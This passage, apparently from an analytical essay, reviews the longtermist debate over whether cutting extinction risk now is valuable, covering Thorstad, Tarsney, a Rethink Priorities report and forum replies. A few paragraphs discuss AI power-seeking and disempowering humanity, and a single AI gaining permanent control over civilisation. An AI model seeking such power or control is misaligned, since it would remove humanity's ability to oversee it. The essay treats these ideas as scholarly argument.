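One reader replied that lasting high risk is strange too. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would be all but impossible at 20% a century. If risk is that high now, it must have risen sharply, and the question is whether it will stay high or fall again. The reader drew a comparison with individuals, whose risk of death rises for a while with a serious illness or a gunshot wound but hardly ever stays at one in four for period after period.

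Another reader objected that risk could also oscillate, wander at random or keep rising, and that many such paths leave it high in the long run. If big jumps are rare, the present level may well persist. The first reader admitted overlooking oscillation, and now thought that before looking at the evidence one might be 90% to 99.9% confident that the time of perils hypothesis is false, which is still far short of million-to-one odds against it. The second reader doubted that the exercise was worth much, since the risk comes from technology and predicting it requires looking at technology.

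A further argument resembles Sittler's few-causes picture. Forecasters don't know the true risk, but the worlds in which humanity survives for 79 centuries are mostly ones where the risk was low, so the risk in the 80th century is probably low too. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The average risk is about 10% today, but it falls to about 0.3% after twenty centuries of survival, because nearly all the high-risk worlds have ended by then.

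This is a good reason to expect survivors to face lower risk, but it does not make reducing risk now more valuable. The risk is constant in both kinds of world, so a 10% cut is worth 0.1v in each. Combining the average risk today with the average length of the future would give 5.6v but, as one participant warned, that pairs the risk reduction from the dangerous worlds with the long future of the safe ones. In a time of perils, the same world must be dangerous now and safe later. This can happen in Sittler's picture if people remove the causes of danger, but not if those causes were never serious.

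Thorstad acknowledged that many pessimists already expect a time of perils, and said his paper could be read as showing that they probably should. One reader listed reasons to think a stable, safe civilisation is more than 50% likely within a few centuries, including cheap detection of pathogens, local production that could recover from disruption, and AI systems that enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction. This reader argued that Thorstad could treat such a future as irrelevant only if he were almost certain it wouldn't happen.

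Thorstad's best answer was that risk has to stay low after it falls. Today's destructive technologies are unlikely to be the last, so risk might fall for a while and then rise again. This can greatly reduce the value of cutting risk now. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries the risk per century is 0.01%, except in one century out of every hundred, when it returns to 20%. A 10% cut today is then worth about 8v instead of 160v. The pessimist therefore has to show more than that humanity will solve its present problems. This is why so much of the discussion turned to AI, which might prevent later problems as well.

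### Whether AI could end the dangerous period

In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other existential risk, an idea he takes from Bostrom. He thought the argument raised too many questions to settle in one paper. In his forum post, he added that getting it right becomes even more important if the other arguments fail.

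*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the forum, distinguishes risks that accumulate with time, such as nuclear war, from transition risks, a category it takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt. Humanity faces a transition risk once, while something new is arriving. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if people survive its arrival, that danger may not come back. Such a system may also prove impossible to build. If a benign one gained a permanent advantage over its competitors, it might remove the other dangers too. The critique puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and cites Beckstead in support. When a reader asked why 5%, the reply was that it was a subjective judgement.

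Even this rough figure makes a large difference. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and a benign AI then lowers the risk to one in a million per century, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 16,000v, and 5% of that is 800 times the value of the present century. But the AI would have to remain benign for a very long time. One reader of Thorstad's post doubted that it would keep human values for millions of years, or be able to cooperate with AIs in distant colonies whose values might differ.

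Thorstad has since questioned whether superintelligence will arrive in the way this argument usually supposes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he disputes the idea that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves until they far surpass humans. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Bostrom relied on the claim that computer hardware had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, and Thorstad replied that the effort had been increasing. This matters to the time of perils mainly because slower AI progress could prolong the dangerous period. At 20% risk per century, each extra dangerous century cuts the value of acting now by about a fifth, so a delay of three centuries would only halve it. AI that improved gradually could still end the dangerous period soon enough.

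Thorstad's more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and would end up permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would lack such restraint to a catastrophic degree. He concludes that doubts about AI risk may weaken the case for longtermism, since many longtermists consider AI the largest existential risk this century.

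The paper has mixed implications for the time of perils argument, however. If AI is less dangerous, there is less risk to remove this century, so reducing that risk by a given fraction is less valuable when the dangerous period is short. But if advanced AI is unlikely to seize power, it is also more likely to be the kind that could help reduce the other risks.

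## Predicting the far future and being unsure which model is right

Each of these models estimates the value of reducing extinction risk from assumptions about how risk and population will change, and nobody can make those assumptions with much confidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell toward chance within about five years, and the models cover thousands or millions of years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks whether this uncertainty undermines longtermism. The far future may matter enormously, but people's ability to influence it predictably might shrink faster than its importance grows.

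Tarsney names three precedents for his models: the appendix of a 2016 article on climate policy by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, Appendix E of *The Precipice*, and Sittler's manuscript, which he cites as "Sittler (ms)". Tarsney thinks these authors mainly wanted general analytical insights, such as whether a fall in risk should make people willing to pay more or less for further reductions. That is a fair description of Sittler, whose numbers mostly illustrate his algebra. Tarsney wants numerical estimates, and gives up some mathematical simplicity to get them.

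Tarsney added the acknowledgement of Sittler between drafts. Tarsney (2019), an October draft with the same title, has both of Tarsney's models but does not mention Sittler. Tarsney (2020), a May draft, cites him in the same words as the final version. In all three versions, Tarsney uses his own equations rather than Ord's.

### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist who can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, he assumes that the health grant saves about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 healthy years of life. For the risk grant, he counts only benefits that come more than a thousand years from now.

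To estimate how much the risk grant helps, he imagines all of humanity working only on survival for a thousand years. He thinks this would raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he assumes the grant raises the chance by two trillionths of a percentage point, or p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He means this to be very pessimistic. An estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷, five million times as high.

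Even if the grant prevents extinction, later events can cancel its effect. Humanity might still die out later, or, had it died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. Ord's model has no such replacements. Tarsney assumes that both kinds of event occur at a constant combined rate of r a year, so the grant's effect lasts until year t with probability e⁻ʳᵗ. The rate therefore works like a discount rate, as extinction risk does in Thorstad's argument.

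In Tarsney's steady state model, people never settle other star systems, and each year of civilisation stays worth 6 billion healthy years of life. The risk grant is then worth about

p × 6 billion / r = 0.00012 / r healthy years of life

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 830,000 a century. (Tarsney also stops counting after 500 million years, which hardly affects the threshold.)

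In his cubic growth model, people start settling the stars in 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people living around the average star. The risk grant is now worth more than the health grant if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. The table gives the risk grant's value as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Cancelling events per year | Cubic growth | Steady state |
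|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00001 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 0.00000001 | 449 billion | 1.2 |

Lower risk makes the grant more valuable even in the steady state, but makes no difference in the constant-risk model. This is because Tarsney fixes p as an absolute change in the chance of survival, regardless of r, while Ord and Sittler use a relative cut in risk. The same difference appears under cubic growth. When risk falls to a tenth of its previous level, the value of Tarsney's grant rises about 10,000-fold over much of the range, while the value of a given relative cut in Thorstad's cubic formula rises about 1,000-fold.

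Tarsney assumes a constant r only from a thousand years ahead, when he thinks any time of perils would probably be mostly over. A pessimist about this century can therefore still expect a low r. But if a risk of 20% a century continued for ever, r would be at least 0.0022 a year, and by Tarsney's formula the grant would produce only about a fifth of one healthy year of life, even with interstellar settlement.

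The thresholds also depend heavily on p. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system one day supports 100 times as much value as today, the steady state threshold rises to 0.006 a year, or about 45% a century. The grant would then be the better choice even at levels of risk that most pessimists would find alarming.

### Small probabilities of enormous value

Nobody knows what r is or whether people will ever settle the stars, so Tarsney thinks it would be a mistake to rely on a single value of r. He weights the possibilities by their probability instead. He gives interstellar expansion at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being no more than one in a million a year. There is then at least a one-in-a-million chance of a scenario in which the risk grant is worth 47 million times as much as the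 health grant, which makes the risk grant worth at least 47 times as much in expectation.

He then adds a 1% chance that settlement proceeds at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and a one-in-a-million chance that future people capture most of the energy of each star and use it to run happy simulated minds. These additions raise the multiple to about 160 billion.

One of the paper's reviewers suggested that fast settlement and simulated minds might deserve probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that his own figures are partly subjective. The multiple of 47 does not depend on fast settlement or simulated minds. To prefer the health grant, the reviewer would also have to give the combination of interstellar expansion and a low r a probability below roughly one in 47 million, or lower still if p is higher than Tarsney's pessimistic estimate.

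Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives if one simply maximises expected value, but perhaps only through fanaticism. He suggests measuring how far a choice depends on remote possibilities by deleting the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and finding how much probability one must delete before the ranking changes. On a pessimistic view, the risk grant's advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone who thinks p is about 10⁻⁷, and that the favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, might have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before preferring public health.

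Under Tarsney's own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities, they have less freedom to do so when they are very uncertain about how much value exists that their choice can't affect. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that even someone opposed to fanaticism must choose the risk grant when it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline.

Tarsney also leaves open whether the future will be good, a problem Sittler discussed at length. A large interstellar civilisation might last but drift between good and bad institutions, so that its existence had little value on average. Tarsney doubts that the good and the bad would cancel so exactly, though he thinks the possibility needs investigating.

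### The Rethink Priorities extension

The research group Rethink Priorities returned to Ord's own model in a 2023 technical report by Muñoz Morán, who calls the existing work "OAT", after Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad, and links to Sittler's paper. The reference list dates the paper to 2023, though Sittler posted it more than five years earlier.

Muñoz Morán keeps two of the model's assumptions, that nothing of value happens after extinction and that an action reduces risk by a fraction of its level. To support the second, Muñoz Morán calls diminishing returns realistic and refers readers to Sittler's discussion of them. Neither Muñoz Morán nor Sittler offers data on how hard it is to reduce risk.

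The rest of the model changes. The time unit is a year instead of a century, because a century is too coarse for questions such as when advanced AI will arrive. Risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period (a "great filter" in the report's terms), rise again for a second one, or decline exponentially. Value can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically, cubically or along a logistic curve. The period of lower risk can last anywhere from one year to forever.

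Muñoz Morán calls this last quantity, how long the risk stays lower, persistence. Tarsney uses the word for how long survival continues to make a difference. A law that lapses after five years has low persistence in Muñoz Morán's sense, but if it prevents extinction during those years, its effect may last for millions of years in Tarsney's sense.

In the report's worked example, the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the expected future from 5,116.5 years to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6 years at today's value. Without the fixed end date, the gain would be about 45 years.

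Muñoz Morán then calculates the value of a much smaller action, a relative cut of 0.01%, in twenty combinations of risk and growth. If the cut lasts five years, it is worth the following number of years of the world at its 2023 value:

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
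| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The top left figure is Ord's result again, in years. Cutting one year's risk by a fraction f adds f years, so cutting it for five years adds slightly less than 5f. Even this smallest value, 0.0005 years, comes to about 3.4 million healthy years of life, because the report counts a year of the present world as 8 billion people at 0.85 healthy years each.

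With one dangerous period, cubic growth makes the action about 6 million times as valuable as it would be with no growth. The report's text gives the figure as 11 million, which does not match its own results. Adding a second dangerous period has a much smaller effect, reducing the value by about 18% if there is no growth. The results for logistic growth support a reader's comment to Thorstad that a rapid expansion could make the future enormously valuable even if risk never falls. Under constant risk, the action is worth 180 years with logistic growth, compared with 0.34 years with cubic growth.

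A cut in risk is worth more the longer it lasts, but each extra year adds less because humanity may not survive to benefit from the later protection. With constant risk and value, the small cut is worth 0.0001 years if it lasts one year, 0.0047 if it lasts fifty and 0.044 if it lasts two thousand. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower risk for more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same action a few years later. The report calls for more research on this.

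### Averaging over models

The report does not estimate how likely each scenario is, leaving that to future work. But a reader who takes several scenarios seriously needs a way to combine them, and averaging their risks gives the wrong answer.

The following calculation uses Thorstad's formula for linear growth, in which cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. Suppose someone is equally unsure whether the risk in every century is 20% or 0.2%. The action is worth 5fv in the dangerous world and 500fv in the safe one, so its expected value is

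½ × 5fv + ½ × 500fv = 252.5fv

Putting the average risk, 10.1%, into the formula gives only about 9.9fv, less than a twenty-fifth of the correct answer. The safe world contributes almost all of the average value because value rises so steeply as risk approaches zero. Under quadratic growth the gap is far larger. Averaging the values gives about 250,000fv, while using the average risk gives 186fv.

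If value stays constant, by contrast, the action is worth fv in both worlds, so the uncertainty makes no difference. A small credence in the safe world also makes less difference when value grows slowly. Under linear growth, a 1% chance of the safe world gives an expected value of 9.95fv, about twice what it would be if the dangerous world were certain. Under quadratic growth, that chance raises the expected value more than a hundredfold.

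### How much credence a safe and vast future deserves

Much of the recent argument with Thorstad concerns this kind of averaging. David Mathers asked in a May 2025 EA Forum post, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, whether any leading organisation or longtermist had properly answered Thorstad. Mathers noted that 80,000 Hours was by then focused almost entirely on AI risk, partly for longtermist reasons.

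The most popular reply came from Philip Trammell, who said that others had refuted all of Thorstad's important arguments before Thorstad made them. But the argument Trammell gave was about a different paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that the far future should settle relatively few decisions. Trammell answered with Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument that giving to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as giving to the best GiveWell charity does in the short term. If so, long-term effects decide every choice about where to give a dollar. Trammell said he had also emailed Thorstad an objection to the time of perils paper, but did not say what it was.

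Ryan Greenblatt made the point about credence. He thought a very large future population was far from vanishingly unlikely, since some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes them. He also doubted that low fertility would last, because natural selection favours people who have more children.

Vasco Grilo replied that longtermists often multiply the value of a safe future by the chance of reaching it, without modelling how much reducing near-term risk raises that chance. He suggested that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 may be to postpone it to 2026. This is a good objection to many informal estimates, because a safe future can be quite likely and still be hard to make likelier.

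Another commenter, Leonard Dung, thought Tarsney's paper was the standard response because it allows for uncertainty about models and their parameters, though he said he was comparing the two authors from memory. Tarsney supplies the missing calculation, but his answer raises the worry about fanaticism, so it only partly meets Mathers's request. Trammell later accepted that nobody had written a direct response. He thought the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had mostly moved on, largely because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

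The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog did respond directly, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that people who avert one catastrophe will survive long enough to get there, the value of preventing that catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. The blogger argues that this hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² happy people and that estimate has even a 0.01% chance of being right. The blogger treats Thorstad's doubts about population in the same way. A 1% chance that people will use space to create as many lives as possible reduces the value by only another factor of 100.

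One commenter objected that this makes the case for longtermism depend on a technology that can remove nearly all other risks, as well as on some chance of a very large population. The commenter thought these extra assumptions would make longtermism less attractive to many people, including funders, and work on existential risk unattractive to anyone who does not believe in superintelligence. Another pointed out that large offers are often less credible than small ones, so probability may fall as the promised value rises. The post already argues that probability would have to fall in proportion to value for this objection to work, and that anyone unsure of that rule should doubt it.

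In December 2025 Thorstad called this style of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that critics assign a modest probability to a remarkable claim without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, including terrible ones. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis requires that risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. Thorstad sees no reason to start with a probability of 1% for that combination.

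He also objects to using the gambit repeatedly. In a podcast interview that a commenter quoted in Mathers's thread, he described his strategy as "shedding zeros". Longtermists often reply to each of his arguments that their case would still hold after losing a few orders of magnitude, and he asks whether it would hold after all the losses combined. Each concession also makes the favourable scenario less probable, which makes fanaticism harder to avoid.

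The comparison with carols is weak because, as one reader pointed out, nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction and many people will work to prevent it, while nobody is trying to bring about endless carols. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that he had been making a point about logic. Even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, he argued, reducing risk could still have high expected value, because a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true might be enough. He thought that people could reasonably start from different probabilities and that neither side had a special burden of proof. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand expected value, and that he leaves them to judge how improbable the hypothesis is.

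By Muñoz Morán's figures, a small chance of a later safe period adds little to the value of the small action unless the future's value also grows. A 1% chance of one dangerous period followed by safety, with no growth in value, adds less than a fifth to what the action is worth under constant risk. With cubic growth, even a one-in-a-million chance adds about 0.055 years, over a hundred times the constant-risk value of 0.0005. To bring that contribution below 0.0005 years, Thorstad would have to put the probability of safety and cubic growth together below about one in 100 million.

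Thorstad's demand for evidence resembles Sittler's reply to Beckstead that one has to say what causes the risk. Nobody mentions Sittler's paper in Mathers's thread, the Bentham's Bulldog post, or the comments on that post.
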